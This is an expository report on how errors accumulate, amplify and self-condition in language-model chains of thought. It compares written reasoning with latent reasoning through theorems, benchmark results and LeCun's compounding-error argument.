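# Chain-of-thought checkpoints and error amplification in language-model reasoning

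## Written reasoning, checkpoints and the ways errors grow

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes an answer by running repeatedly. Each run takes in the user's question and everything the model has written so far, then adds one token to the end. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this process as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ runs, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append".

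The network has a fixed number of layers, so each run can do only a limited amount of computation, however hard the question is. Only the text passes from one run to the next. (In practice the software keeps some internal values from earlier runs in a "key-value cache", but only to save time; the model could rebuild all of them from the text.) Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board between losses. That person would solve a long problem by writing partial results on the board, and could detect an error in one of them only from what was written there.

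A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. The practice took shape when Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write out the steps of sums such as 29 + 57, including the carries, in a "scratchpad" before the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got large models to write similar text without extra training by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. They also introduced the name "chain of thought".

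In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that answered immediately gave 27. When the prompt included a worked example with its reasoning written out, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer. Developers now train many models to write such reasoning whatever the prompt. In latent reasoning, the model instead feeds its internal vectors back to itself and writes no words.

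### Steps and checkpoints

A step is one unit of the chain of thought that derives a new intermediate result. For example, "3 + 6 = 9" is a step, but "let me think about this" is not. A checkpoint is an intermediate result that the model must write out and can read in later steps. In machine learning, "checkpoint" can also mean a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but that is not the meaning used here.

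This report separates checkpoints into three grades, based on what happens after the model writes them: merely written, checked and isolated. These labels are specific to this report.

A checkpoint that is only written down stays on the page, but nothing tests it. The carry digit in Nye and colleagues' scratchpad is a good example. The model adds 9 and 7, writes 6 and a carry of 1, and uses the 1 in the next column of the sum. If the model had written a carry of 0 by mistake, it would have used the 0 instead.

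At a checked checkpoint, the result is tested before the reasoning continues. The test can be a review by the model itself, a comparison with other samples from the same model, or a check by a program. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, survey methods in which a model criticises its own draft, and methods that compare intermediate results with a knowledge base or the output of a Python interpreter. A tester that judges individual steps is called a step verifier.

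Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built a simple checkpoint for algebra. As the model writes, a program picks out each finished equation, puts numbers into both sides and compares the results. If the sides disagree, the system keeps the bad line but deletes everything after it. It then adds a sentence that states the mismatch and announces a second attempt, and lets the model continue. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces*, describe a system for questions about images that deletes more. The model states claims such as "there are three red objects" in a form that a program can test. When a claim fails, the system deletes both the claim and the reasoning step before it, then returns to the last claim that passed. They call that point a checkpoint, a narrower use of the word than the one here.

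A check covers only what the tester can test. The algebra program will pass a perfectly correct calculation that starts from a misread question.

With an isolated checkpoint, the system removes the earlier text and carries only the written result forward. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) describes a training method of this kind. The model reasons in chunks of fixed size, for instance 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the context resets to a fresh prompt plus a short carryover, such as the last tokens of the old chunk, and the model continues from there. Isolation removes the record of how the model reached a result, including any earlier mistakes, but it doesn't check the result, so a wrong total can be carried forward as easily as a right one. A system can do both by testing a result before discarding the working.

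### One slip, followed through a sum

People often say that errors "compound" in long reasoning, and the word covers at least three different processes. To see how they differ, suppose a model has to add ten numbers and write the running total after each one. In every row with a mistake, the model makes its first error at the third number, where it writes 41 + 9 = 60.

| Number | 14 | 27 | 9 | 33 | 18 | 6 | 41 | 22 | 15 | 30 |
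|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct totals | 14 | 41 | 50 | 83 | 101 | 107 | 148 | 170 | 185 | 215 |
| One slip, carried along | 14 | 41 | 60 | 93 | 111 | 117 | 158 | 180 | 195 | 225 |
| Correct totals, tripled after the fifth and eighth numbers | 14 | 41 | 50 | 83 | 303 | 309 | 350 | 1116 | 1131 | 1161 |
| The same slip, with tripling | 14 | 41 | 60 | 93 | 333 | 339 | 380 | 1206 | 1221 | 1251 |
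| The slip, then further slips | 14 | 41 | 60 | 93 | 111 | 117 | 168 | 190 | 215 | 245 |

Error accumulation is the rise in the chance of at least one mistake as steps are added. The sum of ten numbers takes nine additions, and each could introduce a mistake. A mistake carries forward without growing, so a total that is 10 too high at the third number is still 10 too high at the tenth. Another mistake would add its own amount and leave the first unchanged.

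Error amplification is the growth of an early error's effect as later steps build on it. In the rows with tripling, the model has to multiply the total by three at two points. It makes the same single mistake and does everything else correctly, but its final answer is 90 too high. Later steps can also shrink an error. If the plain sum ended with a division by ten to get the average, the model would answer 22.5 instead of the correct 21.5.

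*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes both processes with one equation: $e_{t+1} = J_t e_t + \varepsilon_t$. $e_t$ is the error at step $t$, $J_t$ is the factor by which the next step multiplies it, and $\varepsilon_t$ is any new error that step adds. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is 10 at the slip, and $J$ is 1 for an addition and 3 for a tripling. The equation is only an analogy for most reasoning, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. A misread contract clause or a badly chosen theorem has no numerical size that a later step could multiply.

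The difference between adding and multiplying gets large quickly. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analysed a small attention model that learns to improve an estimate step by step and then continues past the length of its training examples. They contrast two recursions. In $z_{t+1} = z_t + c$, each step adds the same amount $c$ and leaves the old deviation intact, which gives $ct$ after $t$ steps. In $z_{t+1} = rz_t + c$, with $r$ above 1, each step also multiplies what is already there, which gives $c(r^t - 1)/(r - 1)$. With $c = 1$ and $r = 1.5$, ten steps lead to 10 in one case and about 113 in the other. (They use "accumulation" for the size of the error, where the definition above concerns the chance of having one.)

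Ordinary training does not obviously guard against either process. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* that a model in training predicts each step from correct earlier steps, while in use it predicts from its own. They bound the damage with a factor for each step, which measures how much an error made there can grow by the last step. When each step depends only on the previous total, the factor is the product of the multipliers in between. Early mistakes therefore do the most damage when errors are amplified. In the tripled sum, for example, a slip at the third number has a factor of 9, compared with 1 for a slip at the ninth.

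Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in its context. The last row of the table shows what this might look like, with new slips at the seventh and ninth numbers. Harder arithmetic can't explain them, because adding 33 to 60 is no harder than adding 33 to 50. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) suggest that the tendency comes from training models to predict likely continuations, since a text full of errors most plausibly continues with another error. As an invented example, suppose the model gets 99% of additions right after a clean history and 97% after a visible mistake. A visible mistake then raises the chance of a further slip in the seven remaining additions from about 7% to about 19%.

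A single transcript cannot show self-conditioning, since the later errors might be due to chance. Sinha and colleagues therefore had models keep a running sum over many turns and edited the record of past answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was often lower at the hundredth turn than at the start, an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer did not show this further drop.

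Whether a step counts as an error depends on how it is scored. Sinha and colleagues count an update as correct if it follows properly from the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Cheng and colleagues compare each step with the true one and report a "snowball rate", the chance that every later step is wrong after a first error. By that measure, the second row of the table is a complete snowball, although the model made only one mistake and the error never grew.

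### The independent-error model

The simplest account of accumulation assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting $n$ steps right is then $p^n$. To find the length $H$ at which that chance has fallen to some level $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms:

$$H = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

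Sinha and colleagues derive this form of the formula from assumptions like those in Yann LeCun's 2023 argument against models that generate text one token at a time.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps. The two models would look almost alike on a test of single steps, even though the pace of errors lets the second complete ten times as many steps at the same odds. For a 90% chance of a flawless run, the 99% model is limited to about ten steps.

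The formula $p^n$ counts only flawless runs as successes. Self-conditioning doesn't change this value because it starts after the first mistake, when the run has already failed. It does affect the success rate once later steps can repair earlier ones.

The formula also doesn't determine how finely to divide a problem, because $p$ depends on the size of the step. Ten small steps that are each 99% reliable will all succeed about 90% of the time, roughly the same as one large step that is 90% reliable. Writing out the small steps therefore improves accuracy if each is more than about 99% reliable and reduces it if they are less reliable. Much of the disagreement over checkpoints is about whether small steps are reliable enough.

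### Whether the model uses what it writes

All of this assumes that later steps depend on the written result. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break faithfulness into four conditions. A step must be causally relevant, so that negating it would change the answer. The conclusion must causally depend on the written reasoning and not on, say, a hint in the prompt that the text never mentions. The text must also include every critical cause, and its reasoning must be sound by the normal standards of the subject.

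Faithfulness matters because a checkpoint can stop an error only if later reasoning uses what the model wrote. If the model reaches its answer without using the written text, correcting the checkpoint will not fix the answer.

In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13. It later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides without mentioning the change, and reaches the correct answer without using the 16 it wrote. Returning to correct reasoning after a wrong step is called a recovery, and a recovery is a silent correction if the text does not acknowledge it.

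Even a result that the model uses may not mean what it appears to mean. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 but stores each term with ten added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. Each new term depends entirely on the stored numbers, but a reader who takes those numbers literally will get every term wrong.

### Four views of checkpoints

The most hopeful view is that writing down an intermediate result rounds off small internal disturbances and gives the next step a clean value to start from, so early errors stop growing. An opposing view is that each written step is another chance to go wrong, and multiplies the probability that the whole chain is correct by another factor of $p$. A third view is that writing alone has little effect either way, and that a checkpoint helps only if something tests it or cuts it off from the text before it. The most sceptical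 view is that the model may not use the written steps to reason at all, in which case forcing it to produce them may change the text without changing how it reaches the answer.

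## The view that writing a step down stops small errors from growing

On this view, writing a step down works like rounding. Inside the network, a running total is a pattern across hundreds or thousands of numbers, and that pattern can be slightly off. When the model writes the total, it has to choose a specific token, so a state close to "50" still comes out as "50", and the next step starts from the written number without the deviation. Digital telephone lines use the same principle. Each relay reads the incoming signal as ones and zeros and sends out a clean copy, so noise doesn't build up with distance.

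### How choosing a token removes noise

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, turn this argument into theorems. Before each token, a network computes a logit for every token it could write next. A logit is a score, and the token with the highest score is the most probable one. Let $l_k^*$ be the logits at step $k$ without any noise, and let $\epsilon_k$ be a disturbance. The disturbance is "sub-decisional" if it leaves the top-scoring token in place:

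$$\text{argmax}(l_k^* + \epsilon_k) = \text{argmax}(l_k^*)$$

The theorem states that if every disturbance along a chain of thought is sub-decisional, the last step has zero chance of differing from the noise-free one. The proof goes through the chain one token at a time. The first disturbance is too small to change the first token. The second run therefore starts from the same question and first token as it would without noise, so it computes the same logits. Its own disturbance is too small to change the second token, and the same reasoning applies to every later token.

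The amount of noise a step can absorb depends on its decision margin, the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. If the top token has probability $I$, the runner-up can have at most $1 - I$, so the margin is at least $\ln(I/(1-I))$. This lower bound is about 4.6 when the top token has a probability of 99%, but only about 0.4 when it has a probability of 60%.

Latent reasoning has no such filter. The model computes each internal state from the previous one, $h_k = f(h_{k-1})$, and any deviation goes along with it. Zou and colleagues describe the growth of that deviation with a Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which $f$ can stretch the distance between two states. Suppose that every step adds independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the state's $d$ numbers. They give the expected squared error after $M$ steps as

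$$\frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2} \cdot d\sigma^2$$

A single step adds $d\sigma^2$, so the fraction is the number of steps' worth of noise in the final state. (When $L$ is exactly 1, it becomes $M$.)

| Steps | $L = 0.8$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 10 | 84.9 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 20 | about 3,300 |

On this account, noise below the margin does not build up in a written chain. By the same account, a latent chain that stretches differences by 20% per step has 85 times the single-step noise after ten steps.

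### What the theorems assume

The result about written chains is nearly true by definition, because it considers only noise that changes no choice and concludes that no choice changes. Its usefulness depends on how often real disturbances stay below the margin, the gap between the top two logits, and this can change abruptly as noise grows. Suppose, for illustration, that noise shifts the gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A token with a margin of 4.6 then flips about twice in a million choices. If the standard deviation doubles, the token flips about once in a hundred choices, and a chain of 100 such tokens has roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one flip.

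When rounding flips a token, a small error becomes a full-sized one. In the ten-number sum, if the state gives slightly more weight to 60 than to the correct total of 50, the model will write "60", and the text won't show that 50 was a close second. An unrounded state might have kept some trace of both numbers. Rounding therefore replaces many small errors with fewer, larger ones, which helps only if flips are rare.

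The theorem also requires the model to pick its most probable token every time. Many systems instead draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability, so even without internal noise, they pass over a token with 99% probability one time in a hundred. Choosing a token can therefore add noise to a chain as well as remove it. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of sampling in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, using Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model solved 71.4% of the problems when it always took the most probable token in its reasoning, and 45.0% when it sampled. Reinforcement learning with ordinary tokens nearly closed the gap, raising the scores to 75.9% and 74.3%.

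Zou and colleagues state the formula for latent reasoning as an equality, but their proof only shows that the error is no larger than the formula gives. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that any step can stretch a deviation, and a typical step may stretch it much less or even shrink it. If $L$ is below 1, the total error levels off. At $L = 0.8$, for example, it never exceeds 2.8 steps' worth, however long the chain. Their plots show successive latent states moving closer together within a bounded region. One would expect this if the steps were shrinking differences, and it fits poorly with an explanation based on runaway growth.

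They also tested the theory by adding random noise to two versions of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. The version that wrote its reasoning kept its accuracy on GSM8K until the noise reached a threshold, then declined sharply. The latent version lost accuracy with even the smallest amounts of noise. This matches the prediction, but the placement of the noise made that outcome likely. In the version that wrote its reasoning, they added noise to the final internal state just before the token choice. Later steps never read that state, so the noise could affect them only by changing a token. In the latent version, they added noise at every step to the state that the next step takes as input.

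### Whether the reset is complete

Noise that arises earlier in the network can affect later steps without passing through the token. At each layer, a transformer (the standard design for language models) looks up values that it computed at earlier positions in the text and stored in the key-value cache. A disturbance in a middle layer enters this cache and can affect the computation at later tokens, whichever word the model wrote. The proof excludes this by assuming that each step depends only on the discrete text.

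Software could remove a random glitch by rebuilding the cache from the text, but it normally doesn't. Rebuilding wouldn't fix a systematic fault, because a network that represents a certain number poorly will do so again every time it reads that number.

The network's depth limits this leak, however. Each layer uses only what the layers below it produced, so unwritten information has to move up at least one layer each time it passes from one token's computation to another's. Once it reaches the top layer, it can continue only as a token. In a network with 30 layers, a disturbance can therefore pass through at most about 30 layers of further processing without being written as a token, however long the text is.

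*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through interpretable intermediate steps such as written reasoning. The paper calculates upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its top-layer state back into the bottom layer, so the unwritten path gets longer with every loop, and there is no fixed limit on the number of layers through which noise can grow. Writing a step down is an incomplete reset, but it does prevent small deviations from compounding indefinitely.

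### Written against latent reasoning

If rounding matters, models that write out their steps should do better than models that reason latently on tasks that need exact intermediate values. Zou and colleagues try to explain results of this kind, which they reprint from the 2024 paper by Shibo Hao and colleagues that introduced Coconut, a method of training models to reason latently. ProsQA, the second benchmark, tests search through a network of logical statements.

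| GPT-2 version | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | ProsQA accuracy | ProsQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Writes its reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Reasons latently (Coconut) | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |

The model that writes out its steps scores about nine points higher on arithmetic than the latent model, but rounding isn't the only difference between them. The writing model used three times as many tokens on GSM8K, so it also had more computation available. Training matters at least as much. Coconut starts with written steps and gradually replaces them with latent ones. When Hao and colleagues left out this gradual replacement, the latent model's score on GSM8K fell to 14.4%, below that of the model that answered directly. Neither latent version rounds anything, yet the gap between their scores is larger than the gap between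 the better one and the writing model.

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing rounding by itself in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*. They trained small transformers on networks of variables. Some variables have given values, and each of the others is a sum, difference or product of earlier ones, reduced to its remainder after division by 23. For example, 22 × 8 is 176, which leaves a remainder of 15. A model gets credit only if every variable is right. Training problems had up to 32 variables and test problems up to 128.

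Two of Altabaa and colleagues' models run the same layers repeatedly and compute one more level of the network on each pass. Both learned from the correct values at every level. One passes its internal state on unchanged. The other rounds its state after every pass by picking the most probable value for each variable and feeding in the standard internal code for that value. As the problems grew beyond the training sizes, the model without rounding slowly got worse, which the researchers attribute to accumulating noise. The model with rounding did significantly better.

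This comparison is the best evidence for the rounding argument, because the two models had the same kind of loop and the same supervision. But rounding did not remove every error. To get nearly perfect results at all sizes, Altabaa and colleagues also had to corrupt some values during training to teach the model to repair a wrong value on its next pass. Their rounding was also tailored to the task, with separate slots for variable names, operations and values.

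In the experiment, however, a model that wrote out each calculation in words and numbers was nearly perfect only on problems up to the size it was trained on. It could handle about 40 variables, and got worse quickly beyond that. It did worse on large problems than even the unrounded looping model. Every token it wrote was rounded too, so something other than a lack of rounding must have caused the failure. Perhaps it couldn't reliably find and copy the right values from a text longer than any it had seen in training.

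Rounding doesn't require words. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 10,000 extra tokens, each standing for a compressed piece of reasoning. To make the tokens, they turned written chains of thought into images, extracted visual features and grouped similar features under one token. On GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using about 6 of these tokens per problem scored 62.2%. The best latent method without such tokens scored 40.0%, and ordinary written reasoning scored 83.1% with about 120 tokens.

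That ordering fits the rounding argument, but no experiment in the paper changes the rounding alone. Much of the gain came from a final stage of reinforcement learning, without which the model scored 47.4%. The 6-token chain was just as discrete as the 120-token one, so the remaining gap of 21 points must come from something other than rounding, possibly length. When Chang and colleagues compressed the reasoning of a related model from about 6 tokens to 3, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 42.6%.

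### The cost of committing early

The ProsQA results show the harm rounding can do. In one problem, Fae is both a tumpus and a boompus, and the model must decide whether Fae is a gwompus or a bompus, given dozens of rules such as "every tumpus is a worpus". The right path goes from tumpus to worpus to shumpus to gwompus. The paths from boompus lead to terpus, rompus, kerpus and several other invented creatures, but never to either answer.

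A model that writes "Fae is a boompus" as its first step has taken a dead end and must detect the error before it can go back. A model that reasons in a latent state can keep several possible next steps at once and drop the bad ones later. On these problems, writing out the reasoning raised GPT-2's accuracy by less than one point over answering directly, while latent reasoning raised it by 20 points.

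Zou and colleagues explain both results by how much probability a model gives its most likely next token. A high probability gives a wide margin against noise but leaves little for the alternatives. In their tests, the latent model's top token usually had a probability between 0.2 and 0.5 on a GSM8K problem and stayed below 0.6 on a ProsQA problem. These measurements come from one problem per benchmark, so they illustrate the explanation but don't establish it.

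Butt and colleagues looked for a way to keep the benefits of both. In ordinary reasoning, the model chooses a token and reads back the internal code for that token. They instead fed back an average of the codes for all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, with random noise added. These "soft tokens" let the model carry several options forward. The noise made the model's attempts differ, so that reinforcement learning could compare them. In ordinary training, random token choice provides this variation.

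The experiments also show how well an unrounded chain stands up to noise. Butt and colleagues tested their trained models with and without noise about a third as large as a typical token code. For Llama 3.2 3B, the noise lowered accuracy on GSM8K only from 74.5% to 74.1%, even though chains could run to 512 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 69.0%. Small disturbances can thus be almost harmless in one model and costly in another, and the difference doesn't come from rounding, since neither chain had any. (A weighted average of token codes does pull each state back towards familiar words, so it may act as a weak form of rounding.)

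Ordinary tokens still worked best at inference. The 3B model trained on soft tokens scored 77.2% on GSM8K when it reasoned in ordinary tokens, almost three points more than when it reasoned in soft ones. With a single attempt per problem, models trained on soft tokens did about as well as models trained on ordinary ones.

The advantage of soft training appeared when the model had many attempts at each problem. Butt and colleagues trained the 3B model on GSM8K and tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the soft-trained model found at least one correct answer for 84.8% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on ordinary tokens. They suggest that ordinary training makes a model overconfident, so its attempts become too alike. Some of the harm from early commitment may therefore come from how developers train models to write, and a model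 trained differently could keep the clean written values with less of that harm.

### Writing only the tokens that matter

If rounding protects exact values, a model might need to write only those values and could do the rest of its reasoning latently. Zhou, Su and colleagues built a system called VITAL to do this (*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, 2026). At each position, a small added network controls whether the model writes a token or feeds its internal state straight back.

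To train VITAL, Zhou and colleagues began with ordinary written solutions. A separate program scored each token's importance, and they kept the top fifth in each step. They replaced each stretch of discarded tokens with a single latent position. As with Coconut, training moved gradually from fully written solutions to these mixed ones. In use, VITAL mostly writes numbers and symbols and leaves out connecting words.

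With GPT-2, VITAL averaged 42.1% accuracy over four sets of arithmetic problems, compared with 38.4% for Coconut's latent reasoning and 45.2% for fully written reasoning. VITAL used 9.6 positions per problem, counting both written and latent ones, while fully written reasoning used 25.9. VITAL therefore recovered about half of the accuracy that Coconut lost relative to written reasoning, using little more than a third as many positions.

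Zhou and colleagues then repeated the noise test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. As they added more noise to the internal states, VITAL's accuracy on GSM8K fell less than Coconut's. The rounding argument predicts this, but VITAL may simply have taken in less noise, because a model that writes some of its positions has fewer latent ones where noise can pass directly to the next step. The test doesn't separate this effect from the removal of noise already present.

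In their most informative experiment, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write only the most important fifth of the tokens, a random selection, or the least important ones.

| What the model writes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Coconut) | 62.0% |
| Least important tokens | 62.1% |
| Random tokens | 64.1% |
| Most important tokens (VITAL) | 65.4% |
| Everything | 71.3% |

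Writing unimportant words made almost no difference, although it should have helped if any written token gave the next step a clean start. A token seems to protect only the information it spells out, so writing "the" does not protect a running total that remains in the model's internal state. A required line of text is therefore useful as a checkpoint only if it contains the value that later steps need. However, the differences are small, and most of Zhou and colleagues' results come from single training runs.

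Accuracy generally rose as VITAL wrote a larger share of its tokens, but fully written reasoning still scored almost six points higher. Either the importance scores miss some useful tokens, or the less important tokens help collectively, for example by adding computation.

The gap between latent and written reasoning also depends heavily on who trained the latent model. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Coconut scored 60.2% on GSM8K with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, nine points behind written reasoning. Chang and colleagues list it at 16.9% with the 4-billion-parameter version, 66 points behind written reasoning and below the 27.4% for answering directly. Noise in the latent chain can hardly explain such a difference between two uses of the same method. Training problems are a more likely cause, and comparisons like these can't show how much of the gap between latent and written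 reasoning is due to rounding.

### Problems that need many steps in sequence

Written steps also let a network carry out longer computations. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and a model has to work out where each cup ends up. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the one before. A network with 30 layers has only 30 rounds of processing before it must produce a token. If it writes down the arrangement after every swap, it can start from the latest arrangement and apply only the next swap. It can then track more swaps as the text gets longer, without needing a larger network.

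Not every problem that people solve step by step needs this. To add ten numbers, a network can add five pairs at once and then combine the results, finishing in four rounds instead of nine. It can group the swaps in a shuffle in a similar way, but the number of rounds still rises slowly with the number of swaps, and a network's depth is fixed. For some other problems, no known shortcut avoids most of the steps.

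Complexity theorists have shown that a single run of a transformer, with realistic limits on the precision of its numbers, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve these problems using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that written steps extend this range. The gain is slight if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the length.

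In 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a related result, that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit with about $T$ gates if it writes $T$ steps. The claim that it can't do this in a single run, without written steps, depends on standard conjectures about which problems can't be solved efficiently in parallel.

This is also why Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat written text as a place to monitor a model, since a sufficiently long sequential computation has to pass through it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of the measure that depends only on a model's design, training recipe and manner of use. Across open-weight models, this version closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. These models therefore still need some way to extend their computation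 on long sequential problems. The layer count is an upper limit that trained models may not reach.

This argument supports taking more steps, but it doesn't show that the steps have to be written. A latent loop also gives the network another pass through its layers, and Altabaa and colleagues' looping models solved deeper problems by making more passes without writing any text. Written tokens add the rounding, along with a record that people and programs can inspect.

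The theorems also don't establish how reliable a written chain will be. They show that some setting of a network's weights can carry out the computation correctly, but training may not find that setting. A model with the capacity to follow 100 swaps of the cups can still get any one of them wrong.

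## The view that every written step is another chance to go wrong

The pessimistic view of checkpoints starts from the gap between what a network could compute and what it computes reliably. Later steps build on each written result, so every result adds a place where the whole chain can fail. Some people who hold this view worry only about error accumulation, while others also worry about error amplification or self-conditioning.

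### LeCun's argument

The best-known version of the argument fits on one slide. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, drew a small tree of correct answers inside the tree of all possible token sequences. He let $e$ be the probability that any token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

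This probability falls exponentially towards zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", meaning models that write one token at a time and read what they have already written, and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. His proposed alternative predicts the results of possible actions and searches for a sequence that meets a stated goal. He repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

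The formula is the independent-error model again, with tokens in place of steps. The slide omits its three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* as a constant error rate, independent errors and no correction of earlier errors. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, then asked whether training might pull a model's text back towards the truth.

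The argument sets a much stricter limit if each token counts as a step. At a 1% error rate, a model has an even chance of completing about 70 steps, which would then be only a few sentences. Its rate of fatal errors would have to fall to about one per 14,000 tokens to give it an even chance of getting through 10,000 tokens. Models now write chains of thought of that length and often reach the right answer, so either the error rate is tiny or one of the argument's assumptions is false.

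Independence is the least important of the argument's assumptions. Let $e_t$ be the chance of leaving the tree of correct answers at token $t$, given that every earlier token stayed inside it. The chance of a correct answer is then the product of all the terms $1 - e_t$, whether or not the errors are independent. The predicted collapse in accuracy depends on $e_t$ staying well above zero throughout the text, but most tokens in a solution carry almost no risk. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains ten real decisions, each with a 1% risk, and the other tokens carry almost none. It will be correct about 90% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens carried a 1% risk, it would be correct about 0.004% of the time.

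In the picture of the tree, a branch that has left the correct region never returns, which amounts to assuming that errors are permanent. But a text that contains "3 + 6 = 8; no, 9" can still end in the right answer. If the set of correct answers includes such texts, $e$ is the rate of mistakes that the model never repairs, which can be far below the rate of visible mistakes. Miranda accepts the algebra and proposes to test whether real systems follow the curve, especially those in which a program checks the steps.

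### The same problem in imitation learning

Researchers who trained machines to copy an expert's actions ran into this problem before large language models existed. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed it in 2010. Suppose a program learns to drive by predicting what a human driver does in each situation, and it errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the human encounters. Its first error may leave the car half off the road. The human never drove there, so the training data contains no examples of getting back, and the program may err at every remaining step.

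Over $T$ steps, the program has about an $\epsilon T$ chance of making a first error, which can spoil up to $T$ steps. The expected number of errors can therefore grow as fast as $\epsilon T^2$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1% and 100 steps, this bound is 10 errors, whereas a program that recovered immediately from each mistake would average 0.1.

A language model learns in much the same way when it predicts the next token of human text. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the learner act and then having the expert label what it should have done in the situations it reached. The expected loss then grows only in proportion to $T$, provided the expert can recover from a mistake with little further loss. Reinforcement learning on a model's own chains of thought has a similar advantage, since the model trains on text that includes its own mistakes.

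Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that the squared growth isn't inevitable, even for pure imitation. Ross and Bagnell took the error rate $\epsilon$ as given, while Foster and colleagues asked how small the error becomes when the learner fits whole demonstrations with the log loss, which developers also use to train language models.

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. After $n$ demonstrations, the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run is at most about $\log|\Pi|/n$, however long the run is. Length doesn't affect this bound because longer demonstrations give more chances to rule out a bad candidate, which offsets the extra chances for error in a longer run. A departure can still spoil up to all $T$ steps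 of a run, so the expected number of spoiled steps grows linearly with $T$ rather than quadratically.

The result has demanding conditions. The set of candidates must not grow with the length of the run, which is reasonable if the same network acts at every step. The set must also contain the expert, and no language model reproduces human writers exactly. The theorem still counts against the idea that imitation alone leads to collapse, because under these conditions the error rate per step falls as runs get longer.

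### The tasks that models now complete

LeCun's slide also forecasts that nothing short of a redesign would help. The most relevant evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. These models still write one token after another, so the forecast has failed for this kind of work.

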